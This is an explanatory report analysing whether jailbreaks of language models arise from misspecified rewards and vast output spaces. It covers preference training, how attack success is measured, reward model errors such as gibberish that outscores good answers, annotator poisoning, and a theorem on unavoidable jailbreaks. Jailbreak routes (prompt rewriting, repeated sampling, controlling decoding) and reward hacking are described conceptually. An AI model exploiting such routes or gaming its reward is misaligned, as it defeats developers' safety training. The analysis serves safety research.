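# Reward Misspecification and the Size of Output Spaces as Causes of Jailbreaks

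## How language models are aligned and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt or sampling procedure that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Developers teach refusal largely through preference training, in which people or other AI systems compare replies and the developers train the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones. The trained models refuse most direct requests for harmful help, but some prompts still get harmful replies from them.

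The score that training maximises is wrong in places, and a model could produce far more texts than any training run can check. One explanation of jailbreaks is that a search can therefore find harmful text that scores well, or harmful text that training never made impossible. Whether this explanation is right depends on how preference training changes a model's probabilities.

### A model as a distribution over texts

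A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π is the model (called a policy in reinforcement learning), and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of its reply. The output space is the set of all replies the model could give to the prompt. Its size grows exponentially with the length of the reply, and the model gives almost every reply in it a tiny but nonzero probability.

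A single reply is one sample from a distribution, and it can be unrepresentative of the other possible replies. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's harmful mass for a prompt as the sum of π(y|x) over every reply of a given length that a judge would call harmful. Two models can both refuse when asked once and still have very different harmful masses, because a refusal shows only that one sequence of tokens was safe.

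A model's reply also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives the same reply to the same prompt each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, after a setting called temperature has flattened or sharpened the probabilities.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. In the first, developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and fine-tune it on high-quality examples of the tasks they want it to do, such as dialogue. The fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference model, π_ref.

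Next, the reference model writes two replies to the same prompt and a labeller picks the better one. To turn such choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each reply has a hidden reward r and the labeller's choice is a noisy reading of the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

The right-hand side equals σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one reply's reward is higher by 2, that reply has about an 88% chance. Developers then train a network, called the learned reward, that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number. They choose its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected comparisons, where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. A comparison adds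 a large loss when the network scores the rejected reply well above the preferred one.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the result. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a score of 2 on another. The pairs of replies are sampled from the reference model, so the data will contain few replies of a kind that the model rarely writes.

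The hidden reward in the Bradley-Terry model reflects the labellers' preferences. It may differ from the true reward, which is the score a reply would get if the designers' intentions were captured perfectly, and a network that reproduced every labeller's choice would also reproduce that difference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a "gold" reward that reflects preferences perfectly from the "proxy" that developers have.

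### The objective and its solution

In the last phase developers train the model to score well without straying too far from where it started. They maximise, averaged over prompts,

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a reply drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over replies drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts its probability on texts that the reference model finds unlikely. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety in the replies, and it keeps the model near the texts on which the learned reward is accurate. The second reason is telling. The standard recipe already assumes that the learned reward will fail somewhere, and the KL penalty is a hedge against going there.

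This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and write the penalty out as an average, so that the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

Now define Z(x) as the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all replies, and define a new distribution

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

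It is a proper distribution, since its values are never negative and dividing by Z(x) makes them sum to one. Substituting it in, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence is left to reduce, and Gibbs' inequality states that a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore π\* itself:

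π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Ideal preference training multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A smaller β makes this factor grow faster.

Suppose that for some harmful request the reference model refuses 20% of the time and complies 80% of the time, that the reward is +1 for every refusal and −1 for every harmful reply, and that β is 0.2. The solution then gives harmful replies a total probability of about 1.8 in 10,000. Training has reduced that probability by a factor of more than 4,000, but it can't reach zero with finite rewards, because any text that has a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability after training.

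Next, suppose that one unusual style of harmful reply, which the reference model writes once in a thousand times, wrongly gets +1 as well. After training, about 0.5% of replies are in that style. If it gets +2 instead, the share is about 43%. Errors at the top of the scale have large effects because a reply's weight grows exponentially with its reward.

The formula describes the target of training, which a real model may not reach. Its derivation lets π be any distribution, while real training adjusts a finite network for a finite time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared common methods with the theoretical optimum on a safety task and a summarisation task. Two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close. An argument that relies on the formula therefore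 needs further reason to think that the deployed model got near the optimum.

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The log ratio of the two models' probabilities, called the implicit reward, therefore recovers the reward up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the Z(x) terms cancel because both replies answer the same prompt. The comparisons then train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint stays in force through the reference model.

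*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extends the backwards reading, which infers a reward from the trained model, to any model fine-tuned from a reference model, whatever the training method. This is useful because companies rarely publish their reward models. But the implicit reward is defined by how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour, so it need not match any score that the developers wrote down or trained on.

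### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Xie and colleagues define jailbreaking as turning a malicious instruction into a new prompt that keeps the meaning and draws out the behaviour that alignment was meant to prevent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a wider definition, under which an attacker may also keep the prompt and change the system's settings, such as its decoding scheme. The wider definition fits this report better because it includes changes to sampling. It also covers attacks that work in quite different ways.

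- **A direct request.** Someone asks plainly, once, and gets a harmful reply. Refusal training simply failed on that request, and no attack took place.
- **A rewritten prompt.** The attacker replaces x with some x′ that asks for the same thing. Every probability in the product formula now depends on x′, so the model has a new distribution over replies, and perhaps one that no training comparison ever touched.
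- **Repeated sampling.** The prompt stays as it was and the attacker draws again and again. At fixed settings the distribution does not move at all. If one draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Sampling a model repeatedly can be enough to get a harmful answer from it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 unaltered harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

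These are percentages of requests, not of replies, as attack success rates generally are. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that a judge marks as harmful, within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts can greatly change the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize an earlier comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The two percentages measured different things, because the first method could use the best of 392 sampled replies per request, while the second had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time.

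As a baseline, they then took 160 requests from another published evaluation and, without rewriting them, sampled Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times per request at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original evaluation had reached 88% on that model. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because the judges differed, and many of the supposedly harmful requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, a jailbreak prompt should have to outperform plain resampling before its success is attributed to the prompt.

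The judge is usually another model, and its mistakes also distort the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for single replies is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

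Drawing more samples per request makes a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as broken after 10,000 samples, even if the model refused every time. The 17.9% for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than this, at least on Olmo's refusals, but part of the rise that Angell and colleagues report could still be judge error.

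### The explanation as four premises

With these pieces in place, the explanation comes down to four claims:

1. The learned reward has errors: for some prompts it ranks a harmful reply above a better one.
2. The output space is too large for training to find those errors and correct them.
3. Some search reaches the wrongly scored replies, whether by optimisation during training, by rewriting prompts or by sampling many times.
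4. Jailbreaks are cases of this.

Sources differ in how far they support all of these claims. Xie and colleagues make the last one, calling misspecified reward the primary cause of models' vulnerability to attack. Lukas (2025) is more cautious in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of a mathematical paper. The paper proves that a reward model can have low average error on its training data while the language model trained with it behaves badly. Lukas calls this a "potential explanation" of jailbreaks, but adds that the analysis concerns the worst case and that it is still unknown how far such cases cause the failures seen in practice.

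The two works also differ in how and when errors in the reward are found. In Lukas's example, training itself finds a harmful style of answer that the reward model overrates, and the finished chatbot uses it. In Xie and colleagues' work, an attacker searches after training for prompts at which the reward is wrong. Evidence that one of these happens is not necessarily evidence that the other does.

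Either premise can fail while the other holds. In the hypothetical example above, harmful replies still had a probability of 1.8 in 10,000 even with every reply scored correctly, so 10,000 samples would include at least one about 84% of the time. Since repeated sampling can succeed even when the learned reward has no errors, its success is weak evidence of misspecification.

Or the errors might be real but follow a pattern. If most of them came from one underrepresented language, a modest number of new comparisons in that language might fix them all, and the size of the output space would hardly matter.

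Errors can also sit out of reach. With β at 0.2 as before, a harmful reply to which the reference model gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would have to outscore a refusal by about 9 points before the ideal trained model produced it as often as it refused. A reward model may well contain mistakes that large, but it is not obvious that it must. (An attacker has a way round this, which is to find a different prompt under which the same reply is no longer so unlikely.)

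Even if the first three premises are all true, jailbreaks could have another cause, such as training that stopped well short of its target. The most direct evidence against the fourth premise would be a successful jailbreak prompt for which the learned reward is still higher for the refusal than for the harmful reply. Finding one requires access to the reward model the developers used.

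## What makes a reward function misspecified

Xie and colleagues define misspecification separately for each prompt. Suppose people have labelled reply y⁺ better than reply y⁻ for a prompt x. The reward function is misspecified at x if r(x,y⁻) > r(x,y⁺). A reward function can therefore rank replies correctly for nearly every prompt and still be misspecified at a few. Most misrankings, such as scoring a dull poem above a good one, have nothing to do with safety. A misranking could help explain a jailbreak only if a harmful reply outscores a harmless one.

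Because the definition relies on human labels, it misses the labellers' mistakes. It also depends only on the order of the scores, while the result of ideal preference training depends on the gap between them. A reward can therefore be too weak to produce a safe model without being misspecified anywhere. In the earlier example, the reference model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time and β is 0.2. If a refusal scores +0.1 and a harmful reply −0.1, the order is correct, but ideal training still leaves harmful replies with about 60% of the probability.

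### Where the errors come from

Some errors arise because the comparisons leave out something the designers wanted. A labeller who knows no chemistry may not notice that one of two fluent replies gives real help with a dangerous synthesis, so the learned reward can't reflect the difference. Comparisons can also leave out who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on the preferences of particular users, and the best model tested stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix these errors, because the new comparisons lack the same information.

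Accidental labelling errors mostly shrink the differences between reward scores. Suppose labellers should prefer one reply over another 99% of the time, but 10% of labels are flipped by accident. The recorded preference falls to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap shrinks from log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 to log(0.892/0.108) ≈ 2.1. With enough data, the gap changes sign only if more than half the labels are wrong, but chance can reverse a ranking that rests on very few comparisons.

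Deliberate poisoning is more dangerous. Xie and colleagues note that annotators could mislabel replies to misguide training. They can concentrate on one kind of prompt, so that most labels for those prompts are wrong while the dataset as a whole looks clean.

The last source of error is extrapolation. A learned reward scores any text, including text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the training data barely constrain the score. Developers usually build the network from a pretrained language model, whose tendencies can affect the scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in ten open reward models. Models built from the same base ranked replies slightly more alike than their benchmark positions would predict, and common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value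 Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases in the same ten models to their pretraining.

### When the reward is not at fault

A model trained on a good reward can still behave badly if training fails to optimise that reward. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model by PPO with 17 different reward models, and found that a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better language model. When the reward model shared the language model's origins and training prompts, the trained models performed about equally well, even though the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When the reward model came from a different starting point, performance dropped sharply, and some of the top-scoring reward models brought no improvement.

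Best-of-N sampling was much more predictable. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. These experiments measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so they say little about refusals directly. But they suggest a way to locate the fault in a model that complies with a harmful request. If the developers' reward model, used to pick among sampled replies, reliably picks a refusal, the problem probably lies in the training. (This checks the reward only on the replies that happened to come up.)

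A reward function can match its designers' intent even when their aims conflict. Suppose they intend the reward to be helpfulness plus harmlessness. A detailed answer to a borderline medical question gets 3 − 1 = 2, and a refusal gets 0 + 1 = 1, so the detailed answer ranks higher. Anyone who dislikes that result disagrees with the weights, because the reward ranks the two responses as its designers intended. Conflicting aims are therefore a rival to misspecification as an explanation of jailbreaks.

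The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice because developers write guidelines, crowdworkers interpret them, and nobody records the resulting weights. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear what ideal behaviour for reward models would be, because these models blend many people's preferences about several objectives.

### Average error and worst-case error

A reward model can be very accurate on its training data and still have an error large enough to ruin a model trained to maximize its reward. The table gives an invented example with two learned rewards, A and B, for replies to one harmful request.

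| Reply | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward A | Learned reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an offer of safe help | 30% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bare refusal | 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ordinary harmful reply | 19.9% | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Harmful reply in a rare format | 0.1% | −2 | −1.5 | 3 |

Every score in A is three-quarters of what it should be, an error that accidental label noise might produce. A's average error, weighted by the share of data, is 0.375. B is exactly right on 99.9% of the data, and its average error is 0.005, 1/75 of A's. B would correctly order about 99.7% of random pairs of replies from the training data, excluding pairs with equal true reward.

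With β at 0.2 and a reference model that writes the four kinds of reply in the proportions shown, ideal training on A produces a model that gives harmful replies with a probability of about 2 in 10 million. With ideal training on B, about a third of the model's replies are harmful and in the rare format.

A's largest error is 0.5 and B's is 5, and here the largest error matters far more than the average. The theorem Lukas summarises concerns how average error can fail to predict the trained model's behaviour. More testing on ordinary data wouldn't reliably reveal B's large error, because 1,000 random pairs would contain only about two replies in the rare format.

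### How accurate current reward models are

Reward model benchmarks measure how often a model gives its highest score to the reply known to be right in a set of replies. They therefore estimate average accuracy on the kinds of reply their makers thought to include.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues cited an accuracy below 80% for reward models judging subtly different replies. That figure came from *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark of reply pairs on which guessing scores 50%, and is now out of date. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a reward model that scores 89.7% on the benchmark's hard chat questions. Scores have risen even more on *RM-Bench* (2024). The best averages there were once about 70%, and most models did no better than guessing on the hard pairs, in which the wrong reply has the more polished style. *Patterning in Practice*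 (2026) lists a newer model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, that averages 96.0% and gets 93.5% of the hard pairs right.

RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one right reply among four, so guessing scores about 25%. The best model Malik and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. In June 2026 it still had the highest score among the trained scalar models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026). Its scores ranged from 66.3% on following precise instructions to 98.4% on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones, and it scored 96.7% on safety. High safety accuracy seems to require dedicated data. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge that works from written criteria beat the Skywork model by 17.8 points on precise instructions but reached only 72.4% on safety.

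The safety score matters most here. Each item compares one reply that declines the request with three that comply, and the Skywork model scored the correct reply highest on all but about 15 of 450 prompts. So a good reward model rarely scores compliance above refusal on ordinary text when refusal is correct.

When reward models make safety errors, they often overrate refusals. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open reward models on the hard safety pairs of RM-Bench. The models scored the right reply higher 89% to 98% of the time when it was a refusal, and 45% to 86% of the time when it was an answer. A reward that overrates refusals would make a model annoying but not easy to jailbreak.

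Reward models do worse when someone designs the wrong replies to exploit their weaknesses. Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of replies in which one reply is good and the other contains a single deliberate flaw, such as invented authority or a missing caveat. For the legal and policy questions, a language model rewrote each good reply to add the flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results. The eight reward models tested each scored the good reply higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Accuracy was much lower in some categories, and one model scored the good reply higher only 21% of the time when the bad one had dropped its hedges.

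These errors follow patterns, and Liu and colleagues corrected many of them using a small set of examples. The reward models compute a score by multiplying an internal representation of the prompt and reply by a vector of weights. The researchers estimated the directions in which flawed replies that the models scored too highly differed from good ones, and removed those directions from the weights. Accuracy on the targeted categories rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. This suggests that reward errors are systematic enough to correct, at least when researchers already know about them.

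### Scoring every one-token reply

A benchmark covers only selected replies, but when replies are limited to a single token, every possible reply can be checked. Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

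The ten rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. Another ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" highly, and most of its lowest-ranked items were fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training influenced the first ranking and helpfulness training influenced the second. Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups as answers to a question that had nothing to do with harm. The researchers suggest this is probably because such words appear unusually often in the replies that labellers rejected.

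The human ranking used for comparison with the models came from a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia concepts. The site had 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering over 7,000 concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

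I would not read 65% as the models' accuracy on real conversations, because the website's users aren't a representative sample, the question is odd, and reward models normally score whole replies. Agreement with people was weaker among the hundred concepts that people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the hundred they ranked highest (0.19), which is a more telling result for safety. Christian and colleagues point out that labellers usually choose the better reply and aren't asked for the worse one, which may make the reward less sensitive at the bottom of the scale, where harmful text belongs.

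Higher scores were easy to find with sequences of more than one token. For one of the Gemma-based models, the best single token scored about 4.6, while an automated search over sequences of two or three tokens found one that scored 9.4. Longer searches found ungrammatical strings, often with emojis, that also scored above 9.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) took this kind of search much further in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce text that a chosen reward model would score highly. Before the reward model scored the text, a fixed substitution of tokens turned it into nonsense. This let the search reach strings that a language model would almost never write, and it needed only the reward model's scores.

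Zhang and colleagues targeted two reward models. One was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, which gave GPT-5's answers to 100 test prompts an average score of 17.5. The two substitutions they tried produced gibberish with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8. All 800 samples from one substitution outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, as did 97.6% of samples from the other. On the second target, a Qwen-based model from the same series, 97.9% and 92.9% of samples outscored GPT-5's answers.

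Most gibberish does not score well. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 on the Llama-based model, and none of them beat GPT-5. Scrambled text from the attacking model before its training beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. The high scores are therefore rare exceptions that the search had to find, and they can depend on the full length of a long string. In one attack, cutting the strings from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7.

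So the same model ranks first on a benchmark of ordinary replies but can give nonsense more than twice the score of a good answer. This real reward model shows the same pattern as learned reward B in the table above.

### Whether this matters for jailbreaks

A jailbreak has to produce meaningful harmful text, not gibberish. The attacker writes only the prompt, and the deployed model writes the reply, so a reply that the reward model overrates matters only if training made the deployed model more likely to produce it.

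For text this strange, the KL penalty would probably have prevented that. Zhang and colleagues turned the penalty off during their search. On average, their best gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used for PPO, ideal training lets a lead of 26 points offset a factor of e⁵²⁶ in the reference model's probabilities. That is an enormous number, but over 2,048 tokens it allows each token to be only about 1.3 times less likely, on average, than the tokens of an ordinary answer of the same length. Nonsense would usually be much less likely than that. (The estimate is rough, since strings that repeat themselves become easier to predict.)

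A reference model may write fluent harmful text quite readily, so such text would need a much smaller error in its reward score than gibberish does. The gibberish study shows that a search can find large errors in a reward model with excellent benchmark results, but it doesn't show whether any of those errors occur on fluent harmful replies.

The flawed replies in RewardHackBench are fluent, but most are bad legal advice or answers that miss the point, and few would count as harmful in the sense relevant to jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find readable replies that one reward model scored highly and others scored lower. A search can therefore find readable errors too.

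*Safety in Batches?* (2026) examines harmful content itself, in prompts that bundle several questions together. It used four public reward models as stand-ins for the ones that developers had used in training. The gap between the scores of safe and harmful replies shrank in these prompts, and a check indicated that the unfamiliar format alone didn't explain this. A smaller gap weakens the incentive to refuse, as in the example with scores of +0.1 and −0.1, but the reward is misspecified only if the harmful reply scores higher than the safe one. The results also don't establish how the developers' own reward models would have scored these replies.

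## How large the output space is and what follows from its size

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible replies of exactly 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A developer who collected a million labelled comparisons would have at most two million replies, spread over many prompts, so labellers would have read fewer than one in 10⁴⁶³ of the possible replies. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise that fraction to about one in 10⁴⁶⁰.

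There are too many possible replies for training to check them all. The second premise also requires that training leaves errors among the replies it didn't check. That doesn't follow from the number of replies, because training generalises. A simple program could learn from a few dozen examples to separate replies that contain a digit from replies that don't, and its rule would be right for all 10⁴⁷⁰ strings. Reward models generalise too. The Skywork model described earlier ranked the correct reply first on nearly every safety prompt, though its training comparisons are very unlikely to have contained those exact replies.

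A large output space does harm only where generalisation fails, and there it makes the failures hard to find. It also means that even a tiny error rate can leave an enormous number of errors. A reward model that misjudged one string in 10¹⁰⁰ would still misjudge 10³⁷⁰ strings.

### Strings, meanings and probability

Nearly all of these strings are nonsense, and many of the readable ones mean the same thing. A paragraph with 20 places that each allow three interchangeable wordings has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions with the same meaning. So the harmful replies to one request may number in the billions but describe only a few distinct methods.

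A model also concentrates most of its probability on a small fraction of the possible replies. Suppose its uncertainty at each step is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Most of the probability then falls on about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) replies of 100 tokens. If the uncertainty is equivalent to only 1.2 equally likely tokens, as it might be for a model with a stock refusal, the number is about 80 million. Every other string still has some probability, but the total for all of them is small.

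Which of these quantities matters depends on how developers deal with harmful replies. A list of banned texts has to include each harmful string, while a reward model that picks up meaning has to recognise each harmful method, whatever the wording. Someone who samples a model will come across harmful replies only if their total probability is high enough. For ordinary sampling, ten harmful replies with a total probability of 1% are a greater risk than 10³⁰⁰ with a total probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

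### What a correct reward leaves behind

As the earlier example with β at 0.2 showed, harmful replies can remain even when the reward is right everywhere. To see whether their number matters, take a request for which the reference model gives safe and harmful replies equal total probability. Every safe reply scores 5 points more than every harmful one, exactly as the designers intended, and β is 0.5. Ideal preference training then gives

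harmful odds after training = harmful odds before training · e^(−5/0.5)

The odds before training are 1, so the odds afterwards are e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 in 100,000. Doubling the reward gap would lower the odds to about 2 in a billion, but no finite gap lowers them to zero.

The number of harmful replies doesn't appear in this formula, so the odds are the same whether the reference model spreads the harmful half of its probability evenly over ten replies or over 10³⁰. But the number does affect how easily developers can deal with the harmful probability that remains. With ten replies, a few million draws would almost certainly turn up all of them, and a filter could block their exact text. With 10³⁰, blocking a million replies would remove only one part in 10²⁴ of the harmful probability. Developers would need a rule that recognises harmful replies in general, and that rule could have errors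 of its own.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) attributes the remaining probability of harmful replies to the KL penalty and proposes changing the reference distribution for harmful prompts. Without the penalty, the best model under this reward would give harmful replies zero probability, but a real network wouldn't reach zero because its last step turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, which are always positive. Decoding software can set small probabilities to zero by discarding the least likely tokens at each step, but an attacker who controls the decoding settings can turn this off.

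An attacker who controls only the prompt can still change the starting odds. Suppose a rewritten prompt makes the reference model comply 99.9% of the time instead of half the time. With the same reward gap, the odds of a harmful reply after training are 999 · e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 to 100. The attacker has made a harmful reply almost a thousand times more likely, even though the reward is correct for both prompts. Such a jailbreak would be a counterexample to the fourth premise.

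### Su and colleagues' theorem

In that example, the reference model gave equal probability to the two groups of replies. If it instead gave equal probability to each individual reply, each group's probability would depend on its size, and 22,000 harmful replies for every safe one would cancel the effect of the reward gap. Su and colleagues use such sizes to argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable, without referring to a reward.

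They split each prompt into a concept and a query. The concept is the information content, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and the query is the instruction around it. An attacker may change the query but must keep the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which replies would make sense, while the query affects how probable each one is.

For a harmful concept, E_h is the set of harmful replies and E_s is the set of safe replies, including refusals. The theorem assumes that nearly all of the model's possible replies belong to one of these sets, and that safety training hasn't eliminated the harmful ones.

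Another theorem in the paper explains why a pretrained model would produce harmful replies at all. It measures the model's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of replies. If a share h of the training prompts is harmful, the average error on those prompts is at most 1/h times the bound on average error over all prompts. With h at 1% and an overall bound of 0.002, the average error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2. A model this accurate has to reproduce much of the harmful text in its data. With an overall bound of 0.01, however, the bound on harmful prompts is 1, which is uninformative because every model satisfies it.

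Let n be the number of possible replies. The model's output for a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to one, which Su and colleagues treat as a point in a geometric shape called the output simplex. For three replies the simplex is a triangle, and at each corner the model gives one of the replies with certainty. The harmful zone contains every point where the total probability of harmful replies is at least a threshold p, and the safety zone contains all other points. At the border, an attacker needs to sample about 1/p replies to get a harmful one, so p should be very small.

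Changing the query moves the point. The theorem concerns an ε-bounded adversary, an attacker who can move it up to a distance ε towards the harmful zone. It also treats training as a random draw from the models that training might produce. The chance that the attacker can jailbreak the resulting model is then at least

1 − γ_s · (1 − Φ(a_ε))

with

a_ε = a + √(n−1) · ε

a ≈ (|E_h| − 1 − (n−1)p) / √((n−1)p(1−p))

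Here |E_h| is the number of harmful replies, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The factor γ_s measures how strongly training concentrates models at safe points, meaning those beyond the attacker's reach. It is the highest density that training gives any safe point, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the simplex.

The formula comes from comparing volumes. The attacker fails only if the model lies in the part of the safety zone that is more than ε away from the harmful zone. If that part fills a fraction V of the simplex, training puts the model there with a probability of at most γ_s · V.

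When ε = 0, a coin-tossing calculation gives V exactly. For a point drawn uniformly from the simplex, the probability that the harmful replies have a total probability below p equals the probability of getting at least |E_h| heads in n−1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The expected number of heads is (n−1)p, and a is the number of standard deviations by which |E_h| − 1 exceeds it.

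The table works this out for 1,001 possible replies, with p at 0.01 and ε at zero.

| Harmful replies | a | Share of the simplex in the safety zone | Bound if γ_s = 1 | γ_s at which the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 155.4 | about 10⁻⁷⁰³ | almost 100% | about 10⁷⁰³ |
| 5 | −1.9 | 97% | 3% | 1.03 |

With 500 harmful replies, the safety zone is a vanishingly small part of the simplex. The table gives its exact size. The formula with Φ gives a smaller value, about 10⁻⁵²⁴⁷, because the normal curve is a poor approximation this far from its centre. With 5 harmful replies, the safety zone covers nearly all of the simplex, and even a slight concentration of models there makes the bound useless. Setting ε to 0.1 would raise the 3% to about 90%.

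The size of the safety zone also depends heavily on the threshold p. If an attacker is willing to draw 10,000 samples, a p of 0.0001 would be justified, and the safety zone would then cover less than a ten-millionth of the simplex even if only 5 of 1,001 replies were harmful.

### How much the theorem's assumptions decide

The bound for 500 harmful replies is weaker than a concentration factor of 10⁷⁰³ suggests, because a simplex of 1,001 replies has 1,000 dimensions and concentration multiplies across them. If training narrowed the range of plausible values about fivefold in each dimension, compared with a uniform spread, the density would rise by roughly 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹. Training runs that share a reference model and a dataset could easily produce models more alike than that.

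The uniform spread is also a strange baseline for a trained model. With 500 harmful replies out of 1,001, a typical point on the simplex has a harmful probability of about 50%, and developers train models to move them away from such points. In the example with a correct reward, ideal training reduced the harmful probability from 50% to 4.5 in 100,000, far inside the safety zone for a p of 0.01. One particular finished model is a single point with no spread, so unless it is already within the attacker's reach, γ_s is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound.

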